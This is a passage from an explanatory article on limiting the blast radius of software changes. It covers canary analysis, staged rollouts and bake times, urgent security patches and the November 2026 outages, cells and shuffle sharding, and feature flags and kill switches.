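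False alarms make engineers less willing to act on a failed canary. Davidovič and Beyer report that some engineers at Google dismissed a failed canary and released a broken version. Meta reduced its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year by comparing each verdict with what happened afterwards and showing owners which of their checks were unreliable. Before changing a check, an owner could run the new version on 30 days of past data to see how many false alarms it would have raised and how many real faults it would have caught. Improving the default checks helped more than improving individual custom checks, because most owners never changed the defaults.

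Teams can test the whole process in advance. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley recommend running a deliberately broken version, which should fail, and comparing the current version with itself, which should pass. By repeating the second test many times, a team can measure its false alarm rate. If the team runs the broken version through the real rollout software in a test environment, it also learns whether a "fail" verdict stops the rollout.

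Davidovich worked at Waze, the navigation app. In about 2018, Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Google published the article to promote canary releases, and the article has no explanation of how Waze arrived at the estimate. The estimate is plausible, since new versions and configurations triggered about two thirds of Google's outages in the 2010s and a canary can catch only some of those.

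### What canaries miss

A canary tests only the code that its requests run. If the shop's new version mishandles refunds in a foreign currency and nobody asks for one that afternoon, the canary will pass. More traffic helps catch bugs triggered by rare requests, but not bugs in code that runs only after a later event. The faulty code behind Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, for example, never ran during its staged rollout. To test such code, the team has to trigger it deliberately while the canary is running.

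Other faults appear only at full scale, when the new version overloads components that all the servers share. Suppose the shop's new version sends ten database queries for every request, where the old one sent one. With 5% of the traffic on the new version, the database receives 1.45 times its usual number of queries, which it may be able to handle. At full traffic it receives ten times as many and probably fails. The canary's error rate and response times could look normal for the whole test. A count of queries per request would reveal the problem within seconds, so the team should measure how much each version uses shared components.

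Harm can also spread to the control group through those components. If the canary writes damaged orders to the shared database, servers running the old version will read them and fail as well. Both error rates then rise, and a test that only compares them may find no difference. For this reason, Google recommends also checking the service against fixed targets, such as its service level objective, even though fixed limits cause trouble at busy hours. Meta's system also checks other services that the change is likely to affect, which it identifies from past correlations between services.

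Slow harm may not appear until after the canary ends. If a program fails to release 50 megabytes of memory an hour and the server has 2 gigabytes to spare, it will crash after about 40 hours, long after a three-hour canary has passed. Memory use that climbs steadily in the canary but not in the control group would give an early warning. But if the new version miscalculates monthly invoices, there will be no warning, because nothing will go wrong until the end of the month.

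## Widening the rollout: waves, waiting times and urgent fixes

A canary often passes after handling only a few percent of the traffic for an hour or so. In a staged rollout, engineers then release the new version to everyone else in steps, waiting after each one so that hidden faults have time to appear. They call this wait the bake time.

### Amazon's waves

*Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, a 2020 article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori, describes a typical rollout at the company. AWS (2021) reprinted it in comments to the US standards agency NIST. AWS groups its data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia, and divides each region into availability zones, which should fail independently. In 2020 it had 24 regions with 76 zones. Updating one zone at a time would be safest but could take weeks, so the pipeline (the software that carries out the rollout) works through the regions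 in waves.

| Wave | Regions | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One with little traffic | 12 hours |
| 2 | One with heavy traffic | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The rest | 2 to 4 hours |

A fault in the quiet region harms few customers. The busy region comes next because its customers will probably use every part of the new code. In each wave, the pipeline first installs the new version on a single machine per region or zone, which typically handles at most a tenth of the requests there. It waits at least an hour, then updates the other machines one zone at a time. Many customers run copies of their own systems in several zones, so this order keeps a bad version from breaking all the copies at once.

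The pipeline also waits for a minimum amount of work, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because a new version that nobody has used is still untested. If an alarm goes off during the wait, the pipeline restores the old version, often before the engineer on duty starts investigating. The pipeline doesn't start a stage while an alarm is active, or at night, at weekends or on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond. Many teams also rule out Fridays and late afternoons.

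A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The minimum waits add up to only about a day, so the extra waits within each wave and the restricted hours presumably account for the rest. A team can still release daily, because the next change enters the first wave as soon as the previous one leaves it.

### Rolling and blue/green deployment

Within a region, most AWS teams use a rolling deployment, which replaces the old version on one batch of machines at a time. At most 33% of the machines are out of service at once. This requires no extra machines because each service already has enough to survive the loss of a zone, but that spare capacity is not available for emergencies during the deployment.

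Reversing a rolling deployment means reinstalling the old version on every machine that has changed. Some AWS teams install a new version on 5% of their machines at a time but restore the old one on 33% at a time. If each batch takes ten minutes, installing the new version everywhere takes over three hours, and fully reversing it takes 30 to 40 minutes.

With blue/green deployment, engineers can return to the old version within seconds or minutes, but only while they keep paying for the second set of machines. For a shop with 40 servers, keeping another 40 for a day after a release adds about 3% to the month's server-hours. If the shop releases every day, it pays for twice as many servers all the time. Shutting the old set down after an hour would save money, but the shop could then no longer switch back quickly when slower faults appeared.

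### How long to wait

Suppose a new version has a defect that harms some customers from the start but takes three hours to show in the metrics. The rollout has stages of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%. One fleet-hour of exposure means that all the servers run the new version for an hour, or half of them for two hours. By the time the defect shows, the exposure is:

```
one-hour steps:   1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.50 = 0.61 fleet-hours
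four-hour steps:  3 × 0.01                       = 0.03 fleet-hours
```

With one-hour steps, the last stage is just starting when the defect shows. If the engineers take another half hour to react and the rollout continues, the delay adds 0.5 fleet-hours. With four-hour steps, the same half hour adds only 0.005, because 99% of the servers are still running the old version.

The four-hour schedule takes 12 hours to reach everyone, but most of that waiting does nothing to limit exposure to this defect. If the team waited four hours after the first stage and one hour after each of the next two, the release would reach everyone in six hours and the exposure would still be 0.03. Amazon's long first wait follows the same reasoning. This approach depends on the first stage having enough traffic, since a fault that hits one request in 100,000 may not appear in four hours on 1% of the servers.

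Brooker points out that waiting between stages relies on two assumptions. The first, which Brooker accepts, is that problems become visible some time after a deployment. The second, which is less certain, is that they do so soon enough for a reasonable wait to catch a large share of them. Brooker's counterexample is a long outage at the games company Roblox, caused by a long-standing design fault. More recently, Microsoft traced a worldwide email outage in November 2026 to a bug it had introduced in July (Kerravala, 2026, *Six days, six outages*), and no company would wait four months between stages.

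Teams can check the second assumption against their own records. Suppose a team lists its last 20 bad changes and finds that 15 became apparent within an hour, three more within 12 hours and the other two after several weeks. Extending the wait from one hour to 12 would have caught three more faults, and extending it further to two days would have caught no others.

Deciding whether to count hours or requests is harder. Brooker notes that software usually fails while it is doing work, so an hour without users reveals little. But customers do different things at different times, and a thousand requests on a Sunday may not include the kind that fails on Monday. Amazon's pipeline requires both a minimum time and a minimum number of requests.

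### Urgent security fixes

A slow rollout usually only delays an improvement for customers, but with a security fix, every server still running the old version remains open to attack. In the example, one-hour steps leave 2.39 fleet-hours without the fix before every server has it (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50), and four-hour steps leave 9.56. The slower schedule adds 7.17 fleet-hours of exposure to attackers and, if the patch has a defect, reduces exposure to that defect by 0.58 fleet-hours.

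If one patch in fifty has such a defect, the slower schedule is worthwhile only when an hour with the defect does more than about 600 times the damage the team expects from an hour without the patch. This is quite possible while nobody knows how to exploit the flaw the patch fixes, but much less likely once attackers are searching the internet for vulnerable servers.

The time available to deploy a fix can be very short. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many web servers use, released a patch for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. In an advisory that day, the US National Security Agency warned that attackers could take control of a server without any prior access. It called for immediate patching across the US government and advised any organisation that couldn't patch at once to take affected systems offline. By 26 October, attackers were exploiting both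 flaws, according to a US government list cited in EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026). If a rollout had started on the day of the patch and moved at Amazon's normal pace, it would have finished around 27 or 28 October.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Kobie (2026) reports in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* that they are doing so.

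On the other hand, an urgent patch can break a service like any other change, and engineers have had less time to test it. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said there are now so many fixes that staff can't always test each one fully. A bad security patch is also harder to undo than most changes, because putting the old version back reopens the flaw. The team then has to choose between a broken service and a vulnerable one. If only 1% of the servers have the patch, the team can take those out of service while it repairs the patch.

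The NSA had this problem itself less than four weeks after its advisory, when its internal network for classified communication was disrupted for three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, attributes the disruption to PHP patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up after patching. The NSA described the event only as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

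A failure to restart is one of the easiest faults to catch in a first stage, but only if the other machines are similar to those in that stage. Clayton told Congress that networks often combine equipment from different decades, which makes upgrades harder (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). On such a network, the first stage should include at least one machine of each type.

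### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

The NSA's outage was one of nine within six days that Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed with their reported causes.

| Date | Organisation | Cause reported by 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Software bugs in its network |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Overloaded network, possibly triggered by a new router |
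| 13 November | Workday | Disaster recovery site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | No details |
| 16 November | United Airlines | No details |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in hardware systems on its own premises |
| 17 November | NSA | Patch for PHP flaws |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | No details |

The FAA's failure alone led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Many people suspected a coordinated cyberattack, but officials found no sign of one. Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix vulnerabilities found by AI had caused the week's outages, according to three Washington Sun sources quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through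 more patches at once than their systems could handle (Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026).

The number of patches has clearly risen. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. But Hochstein observed on 18 November that the NSA's outage was the only one of the nine that news reports explicitly linked to patching vulnerabilities. Even in that case, the NSA's advisory does not say that AI found the PHP flaws. Clayton testified, also on 18 November, that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (full statement in Gooding (2026), *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

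The evidence about the banks has since become somewhat stronger. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the bank outages as well as the NSA's. Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security patching for recent banking problems. His explanation is compatible with JPMorgan's statement about a software bug, since a patch can contain a bug or trigger an old one. But it is a general explanation rather than a post-mortem that identifies a patch and what it broke. Executives may also prefer it because it attributes outages to urgent security work rather than neglect.

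AI-driven patching is therefore a well-supported explanation for at most some of the bank outages, and a poor one for the week as a whole. Other kinds of changes seem to have played a part at Apple and probably at the FAA.

### Faster rollouts that keep their stages

AWS handles urgent fixes by shortening the waits but keeping every stage. Its most senior engineers first review the change and decide whether the urgency justifies the risk. The team limits the release to the smallest code change that solves the problem, holds other changes back, and watches the rollout, though rollouts normally run unattended.

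In the example, 15-minute steps would give everyone the fix in 45 minutes, with 0.6 fleet-hours spent without it. They would still catch crashes, failed restarts and large rises in the error rate, which a canary can detect within seconds or minutes. They would miss the defect that takes three hours to appear, which would reach about 2.4 fleet-hours of exposure by then.

A temporary mitigation can make a slower rollout safe. The team might block the type of request that an attack needs, or allow access only from the company's own network, and then release the full patch through the normal stages. Taking the system offline is the most reliable mitigation but also the most disruptive, since it causes the outage that staging is meant to prevent. The Dutch national cyber security centre nevertheless took its own website offline during the response to the PHP flaws. A blocking rule is less disruptive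 but may miss some attacks or reject legitimate customers. It is also a configuration change, so it should go to a few servers first, even if only for several minutes.

Software suppliers can let customers choose when they receive an update. A hospital might take updates immediately on a few office computers and two days later on the computers in its wards. CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, has since given customers more control over timing. The choice helps only if some customers go first and the supplier watches for problems. Customers who wait also remain vulnerable for longer to any flaw the update fixes, so they need to know how urgent each fix is. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the government would ask companies to warn customers before major upgrades so they could prepare.

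Organisations can also treat fewer patches as urgent. In June 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, directed federal agencies to prioritise patches by real-world risk rather than by a standard severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). A severe flaw on a server that attackers cannot reach may be able to wait several days, while a lesser flaw that they are already exploiting on public websites may need fixing sooner. A shop could even roll out the same patch on two schedules, with 15-minute steps for its public web servers and the normal waves for its warehouse machines.

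## Dividing the system: cells and shuffle sharding

A staged rollout limits a change's blast radius only until the rollout finishes. After that, a hidden defect, a flood of traffic or a single damaging request can affect every customer, because they all depend on the same system. Engineers can make the limit permanent by dividing the service into cells. Each cell is a copy of the service with its own servers and data, and it serves one group of customers.

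### How a cell-based service works

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) compares cells to the bulkheads of a ship, the walls that confine flooding to one compartment. If ten cells share the customers equally and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

Suppose the shop divides its 40 servers into ten cells of four. Each cell gets its own load balancer and its own database, which holds the orders of a tenth of the customers. The shop may not need more servers, but it now runs ten databases instead of one. A router in front of the cells reads the customer number in each request and forwards it to that customer's cell. Separate administrative software, called the control plane, creates cells, assigns new customers to them and moves existing customers between them.

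All customers share the router, so a fault in it can cut off every cell. AWS therefore recommends a router that only forwards requests, because a simple program is easier to test thoroughly. The router should also keep its list of customers in memory. Then, if the control plane fails, which AWS considers more likely than a failure of the router or the cells, the shop can't add customers for a while, but existing customers notice nothing.

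Each cell has to survive ordinary hardware failures by itself, for example by spreading its servers over several availability zones. If every cell sits in just one of three zones, losing a zone cuts off a third of the customers. AWS does not design cells as spares for each other, because a healthy cell doesn't have the data of the failed cell's customers, and if one customer's requests caused the failure, redirecting them could bring down the healthy cell too.

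To help teams decide whether they need cells, AWS asks whether it is better for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to have all of them fail. Both do the same damage by the rough rule of share times severity times duration. For a photo site, the first may be better, because reloading the page usually works. But if a purchase in the shop takes ten requests and each has a 5% chance of failing, about 40% of purchases will hit at least one error. The shop is probably better off with 5% of its customers locked out and the rest unaffected.

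### The number and size of cells

With ten cells, one failure affects 10% of customers, and with 100 cells it affects 1%. But more cells mean more copies to install, monitor and pay for. Small cells also need proportionally more spare capacity. A cell of four servers that has to survive the loss of one must keep a quarter of its capacity free, while a cell of twenty needs to keep only a twentieth free.

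AWS advises setting a maximum size for cells and testing a cell at that size. Simulating the traffic of an entire large service is usually too expensive, but a team can overload one cell until it breaks. If the shop's test cell fails at 40 requests a second, the team might cap each cell at 30 and open a new one when the existing cells approach the cap. The service then grows by adding cells of a size the team has already tested, whereas a single database that keeps growing may eventually hit a limit that nobody knew about.

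A cell also has to be large enough for the biggest customer. If a customer outgrows its cell, the team can give it a cell to itself, which some customers will pay extra for, or divide the customer's data further, for example by country.

AWS argues that cells also raise a service's overall availability, because a cell kept to a tested size fails less often and engineers have fewer machines to examine when it does. Without these advantages, ten cells might have ten times as many failures, each a tenth of the size, and average availability would stay the same. AWS's argument is plausible, but it gives no measurements. It is more certain that cells make total outages rarer.

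Small failures are also easier to overlook. If one cell in a hundred fails completely, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, so the team needs separate graphs and alarms for each cell.

### Assigning and moving customers

The most flexible way to assign customers is a table that lists each customer's cell, because the team can put any customer in any cell. With millions of customers, however, the table becomes large and slow to load.

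Alternatively, the router can calculate the cell. It applies a hash function, which turns the customer number into another number that looks random. It then divides that number by ten and uses the remainder to pick one of the ten cells. This spreads customers evenly and needs no table. But adding an eleventh cell would assign ten in every eleven customers to a different cell, and the shop would have to move all their data.

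A common compromise is to hash customers into a large fixed number of groups, say 10,000, and keep a small table that maps each group to a cell. When the team adds an eleventh cell, it moves about 909 groups there, so only about 9% of customers move.

AWS recommends adding a list of exceptions to any method that calculates which cell a customer is assigned to. A team can use the list to put test accounts in the cell that gets changes first, or to isolate a customer whose requests keep crashing servers.

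Moving a customer between cells takes four steps:

1. Copy the customer's data to the new cell, while the old cell's data remain the official version.
2. Make the new copy the official version.
3. Redirect requests that still arrive at the old cell.
4. Delete the old data.

The switch in step 2 is the difficult part. An order placed after copying starts has to reach the new cell before the switch, or it will disappear from the customer's account. If both cells accept orders at once, their records will diverge. Briefly pausing new orders avoids both problems. The team should also check the new copy before deleting the old one, so that it can still recover if the new copy is faulty.

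AWS advises building the mechanism for moving customers between cells at the start, and running more than one cell from the first day. Otherwise, the first customer the team has to move may already be overloading a cell. A company with an existing service can treat it as the first cell, put a router in front of it and move customers out gradually.

### Functions that need everyone's data

Dividing a service by customer works well when most requests concern only one customer, such as a request for someone's past orders. A report on the whole shop's sales needs data from every cell. The router could query all ten cells and combine the answers, a method called scatter-gather, but the report then fails whenever any cell is down. If each cell is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all ten are available at once only 99.0% of the time. A safer option is to copy each day's orders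 to a separate database for reports, because customers can keep buying if that database fails.

Stock is harder to divide. If ten cells sell from one warehouse, two of them could both sell the same last pair of shoes. The shop could give each cell a tenth of the stock, but then one cell will sometimes show shoes as sold out while another still has them. Or every cell could use one central stock service, but if it failed, every cell would stop selling. AWS accepts that some functions must cross cells, but recommends keeping them to a minority of the work and sending the requests through the router rather than directly between cells.

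### Shuffle sharding

Cells confine the harm that one customer can cause, but the other customers in the same cell still suffer. Shuffle sharding reduces this harm by giving each customer its own combination of servers. A "shard" is a group of servers that handles a particular set of customers.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains shuffle sharding with an example of eight servers. Suppose one customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. If all eight servers accept requests from everyone and the customer's software keeps resending it, all eight will eventually crash. If the team divides the servers into four fixed pairs, the request crashes only one pair, but that pair serves 25% of the customers.

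Now suppose the team gives each customer a random pair. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If the damaging customer has servers 1 and 4, any other customer falls into one of three groups:

| Failed servers in the other customer's pair | Number of pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1/28 (3.6%) |
| Exactly one | 2 × 6 = 12 | 12/28 (42.9%) |
| None | 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 | 15/28 (53.6%) |

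Only one other customer in 28 loses both servers, so a complete loss of service is a seventh as common as with fixed pairs.

This benefit depends on retries. Customers who share exactly one failed server send about half of their requests to it. If their software gives up after one attempt, the overall share of other customers' requests that fail is:

```
1/28 + (12/28 × 1/2) = 7/28 = 25%
```

That is no better than with fixed pairs, because a quarter of the servers are down in both cases. Without retries, shuffle sharding only spreads the failures over more people. If the software tries the second server whenever the first fails, the share drops to 1/28. The software should wait only briefly before trying the second server, and each purchase needs its own identifier so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The damaging customer's software will retry too, but it can reach only its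 own two servers.

The remaining servers need spare capacity for the retries. With two of the eight down, each of the other six receives about 29% more requests than usual, and if they can't handle the extra load, the failure will spread.

Giving each customer more servers increases the number of combinations, but it also lets one customer crash more servers. With four servers each out of eight, there are 70 combinations, and only 1.4% of other customers share all four of a given customer's servers. But if that customer crashes its four, the other half of the servers must handle almost twice their usual load. (AWS's earlier article *Shuffle Sharding* gives 56 and 1,680 combinations where the correct numbers are 28 and 70, because it counts the same servers in a different order as a new combination.) Using a larger group of servers is a better way to get more combinations. Pairs drawn from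 the shop's 40 servers would give 780 combinations, and a damaging customer could crash only 5% of the servers.

The simplest way to assign combinations is to calculate them from each customer's name, which requires no records but leaves overlaps to chance. The team can also store every combination and check each new one against the others, so that no two customers share more than a chosen number of servers. It might also require each customer's servers to be in different availability zones. If the eight servers are in two zones of four and each customer gets one from each, only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs remain and the chance of sharing both rises to 1/16, but every customer still has a working server if one zone fails.

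Shuffle sharding works best for servers that store no data of their own, because any server a customer might use needs access to that customer's data. AWS suggests dividing a service with a lot of data into cells and using shuffle sharding only inside each cell.

### Amazon Route 53

AWS invented the method for Route 53, its service for hosting domain names. Attackers often flood such services with fake requests, and a company whose domain name stops working can be entirely offline. According to AWS, adding enough servers to absorb every attack is a losing strategy, because each server costs thousands of dollars while attackers can add fake clients for pennies. Special filtering equipment for every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

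AWS instead divided Route 53's capacity into 2,048 virtual name servers, which it can move between physical machines, and assigned four to each domain. The number of combinations is:

```
(2,048 × 2,047 × 2,046 × 2,045) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 730 billion
```

AWS can therefore give every domain a unique combination. It also guarantees that no two domains share more than two name servers, so when an attack overwhelms all four of one domain's servers, every other domain has at least two left. This guarantee greatly reduces the number of domains AWS can support, because each domain's four servers contain four sets of three that no other domain can have. There are about 1.43 billion such sets, enough for at most 357 million domains.

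The retries require no work from customers, because the programs that look up domain names normally try another name server if one doesn't answer. AWS can also move a domain under attack to capacity reserved for handling attacks.

### Cells that share a bug

Cells do not protect a service from a bug they all contain. If the shop installs a faulty version in all ten cells at once, all ten will fail. Cells limit the harm of a bad change only if the change reaches them one at a time, or in small groups, with enough time between updates to notice a fault. AWS updates availability zones separately for a similar reason. AWS's *Implement change* calls this critical because its availability calculations assume that the zones are independent.

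The damage from a faulty change depends less on the number of cells than on how many have the change when somebody notices the fault. With 100 cells and a four-hour wait after each, a rollout would take more than 16 days, so teams update cells in waves. If the last wave contains 60 cells and the fault appears only then, all the customers already have the faulty version. Some faults occur regardless of rollout order. A program that mishandles a particular date will fail in every cell on that date, even if the cells received it weeks apart. Many AI agents that run one model can likewise share its faults.

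Physically separate sites can still fail together if they hold the same settings. Microsoft's Azure Front Door has more than 210 sites around the world and can route around the failure of any of them, but every site held the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how this contributed to the outage of 29 October 2025. Settings that the software could not handle passed the health checks at every stage, because the crash came only later, during a clean-up task, when the settings had already reached every site.

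Microsoft considers it impractical to reserve separate hardware for groups of customers at these sites, so it planned "micro-cells" that would divide customers within the shared hardware. In March, a second article by Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) still gave June as the target for micro-cells. It also described a simpler form of separation, due in April, in which a site loads most customers' settings only when somebody requests their pages. Most sites would then never load the faulty settings of a customer with little traffic.

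Cells that look independent can fail together if they share a dependency. In the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, customers could not start new servers because the software that managed the physical machines depended on DynamoDB. A team can look for shared dependencies by listing everything a cell needs, including passwords, internet addresses and the deployment tool, and checking which other cells would also fail without each item. The control plane needs particular care because it can change every cell. A team can limit this risk by making it reject any command that affects more than one cell at a time.

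### Cloudflare's customer groups

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, divides part of its system by type of customer. In May 2026 it described how it had split the software behind Workers, its platform for running customers' programs, into several independent services, one of which handles only customers on the free plan. New versions reach free customers first and the most critical groups last. The less critical groups also get updates more often. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of Workers in one week, and often began a new one before the previous one had finished.

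Cloudflare expects a bad change to affect only a small percentage of free customers before its software detects the fault and restores the old version. This expectation is based on the design, and no record of actual failures has confirmed it yet. It also applies only to changes released in stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company already released software to employees first and then to free customers, but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. The order dates back to at least 2019. Willison (2019) mentions, in a note on a Cloudflare outage that July, that the company called the locations reserved for free customers "Guinea Pig".

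Releasing to free customers first makes sense because some group has to go first, and an hour's outage usually harms a hobby site less than a bank. In return, these customers get a free service with no traffic limit, and they receive fixes first as well as faults. In 2024 Cloudflare promised to keep its free plan and listed the plan's benefits to the company, including that free customers "help us do quality assurance (QA) quickly".

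But price is a poor measure of how much harm an outage does. A food bank or a village clinic may use the free plan because it has no money, and people may depend on its website more than on a large company's online catalogue. Free-plan customers also bear the first risk every time. Many of them have probably never read the engineering articles that explain this, and visitors to their sites have even less say in the arrangement.

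The order would be fairer if Cloudflare explained it when customers sign up and let organisations such as clinics join a later group without paying. Cloudflare could also vary which free customers go first, and invite paying customers to volunteer some of their less important sites. Volunteers would also make the early stages more informative, because free customers can't use every paid feature, and a fault in one may otherwise stay hidden until the new version reaches paying customers.

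## Feature flags and kill switches

A feature flag controls which users see a new feature on machines that already have its code, whereas canaries, waves and cells control which machines run a new version. A team can change a flag's setting within seconds.

### How a flag works

In the program, a flag is a condition. The one for the shop's new checkout page might look like this:

```
if flag_is_on("new-checkout", customer_id, default = off):
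    show_new_checkout()
else:
    show_old_checkout()
```

A rule determines who gets the new checkout page. It might turn the page on for employees and 5% of customers, and off for everyone else. The team keeps the rule outside the program, in a database or with a commercial flag service. Each server fetches the rules when it starts, holds them in memory and receives updates while it runs.

LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts*, part of the documentation for a commercial flag service, describes how to pick the 5% so that each customer sees the same version of the page from one click to the next. The service combines the customer's identifier, the flag's name and a fixed value specific to that flag, then hashes the result into one of 100,000 numbered buckets. At 5%, customers in buckets 1 to 5,000 get the new page. A given customer lands in the same bucket every time, on every server, without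 a stored list. If the server instead drew a random number for each request, a customer might see the new page on one click and the old one on the next. When the team raises the share to 25%, customers in buckets 5,001 to 25,000 also get the new page, and nobody who already has it loses it.

Because the hash includes the flag's name, each flag selects a different set of customers. If ten features were each at 5% and used the same buckets, the same 5% of customers would get all ten untried features. With separate buckets, about 40% of customers get at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only about 1% get more than two.

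The team also has to choose which identifier to hash. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* recommends a stable user or account identifier for most releases. If the shop sells to companies, hashing the account number ensures that colleagues see the same version of the page. Requests without the expected identifier need a separate test. If a LaunchDarkly rule splits traffic by user but a request identifies only a device, LaunchDarkly returns the first listed version with a share above zero, which may be the new one.

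Flags also give a cleaner comparison than a canary on separate machines, because customers with the old and new pages use the same servers and caches. But if the new page crashes a server, everyone on that server loses service, including the control group. A flag also controls only the code behind its condition, so the shop should still install the new version on two servers first, with the flag off, and turn the flag on after the installation has passed its own checks.

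### Four kinds of flag

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags by purpose and gives each kind a different lifetime.

| Kind | Example in the shop | How long it should live |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hides the new checkout until it is ready | A week or two, or longer if the launch has to wait for something else |
| Experiment | Shows two versions of a button and compares sales | Hours to weeks, until there is enough data |
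| Operational | Turns off product recommendations under heavy load | Usually short, but a few kill switches stay almost indefinitely |
| Permission | Gives paying members extra features | Often years |

A flag can change from one kind to another. The shop might hide its recommendations behind a release flag while programmers build them, then use the flag in an experiment to see whether they raise sales, and finally keep it so that recommendations can be turned off on busy days. Control of the flag should pass from the programmers to the product managers and later to the operators.

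Hodgson prefers to store flag settings with the code where possible, because each change then goes through the same tests and stages as a new version. Operators can't wait for that during an outage, so operational flags need a faster route. A faster route often has fewer checks, which makes it dangerous for changes that aren't urgent.

### Old flags and untested combinations

Once every customer has the new checkout, the flag is no longer needed, but the condition and the old page stay in the code until somebody removes them. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced this build-up in two large open-source projects. Kubernetes programmers added 603 flags and removed 448 over eight and a half years. Programmers at GitLab, a software development platform, added 3,442 and removed 3,038 in five years. These counts include some existing flags that programmers only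 moved or rewrote. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, about six release cycles for each project. Eight Kubernetes flags and 25 GitLab flags had already lasted longer than any flag their project had removed, so they are permanent in practice.

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash has over 56,000 feature flags and adds about 2,300 a month. In May 2026 the company classified 1,659 flags as stale, meaning mainly that nobody had modified them for 90 days although the code still referred to them. The company estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours, so removing all the stale ones would take between 1,700 and 3,300 hours.

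DoorDash now uses AI agents to remove old feature flags from its code. In an evaluation of 50 removals, 31 were acceptable at the first attempt and 14 after small revisions, at an average cost of $4.79. In the other five, the agents left some dead code behind and an engineer had to finish. Before removing a flag, the agents look up its live setting and an engineer confirms it, because the default in the code may differ from what customers get. Without this step, a removal could bring back the old behaviour. The engineers observed no new bugs in the 50 removals, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a bug rate of up to about 6%.

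Old flags are dangerous because someone can turn them on again, as happened when the trading firm Knight Capital reused one and lost $460 million. Some teams therefore set an expiry date for every flag. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) reports that Slack makes developers enter a planned deletion date and alerts them if the flag is still there afterwards. Developers can ignore an alert, so other teams make an automated test fail once the date passes. Hodgson mentions a harsher version, in which the program won't start, but that seems unwise because a forgotten flag could then block a restart during an outage.

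Flags also multiply the states a program can be in. Ten independent on/off flags have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and no team tests them all. Hodgson argues that teams don't need to, because most flags don't affect each other. He recommends testing the settings that are about to go live, and the same settings with the new flags off in case the team has to switch them off after release. If any two of the ten flags might conflict, six well-chosen test runs are enough to cover every pair of settings, although they could miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of three flags.

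A percentage rollout is poor at finding conflicts between flags early. If two flags are each on for 5% of customers, only 0.25% have both. When both flags reach 50%, 25% do. A conflict missed at the first stage can therefore affect a hundred times as many customers later, though each flag's share has grown only tenfold.

### What a kill switch needs

A kill switch has to be in place before an emergency starts. The shop can switch off its recommendations only if every running server already checks the flag that controls them and can display the page without them. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* advises engineers to identify their "big red button" before making any risky change. It describes how an engineer at Google narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

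The switch must also work when the main system fails. During a 2017 outage that logged millions of users out of their accounts, Google's teams had expected to coordinate the repair over Google's own chat and video services. Cloudflare, which protects its internal tools with its own products, has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. A third-party flag service can also fail. The AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted flag management and delivery at LaunchDarkly, when customers who also used AWS were especially likely to need their switches.

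Each flag therefore needs a safe value for when the flag service is unreachable. OpenFeature's *Evaluation API*, an open standard for flags, requires programmers to write a default into the code, which the program uses after any error. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) describes a later outage in which customers' programs were expected to keep the last values they had received, or use the defaults if they had none. The default can differ from the last value. Suppose the shop turns off its faulty recommendations, the flag service then fails, and a server restarts and loses its stored values. If the default is "on", the recommendations return on that server. "Off" is the safer default for most new features, but "on" is usually safer for a fraud check.

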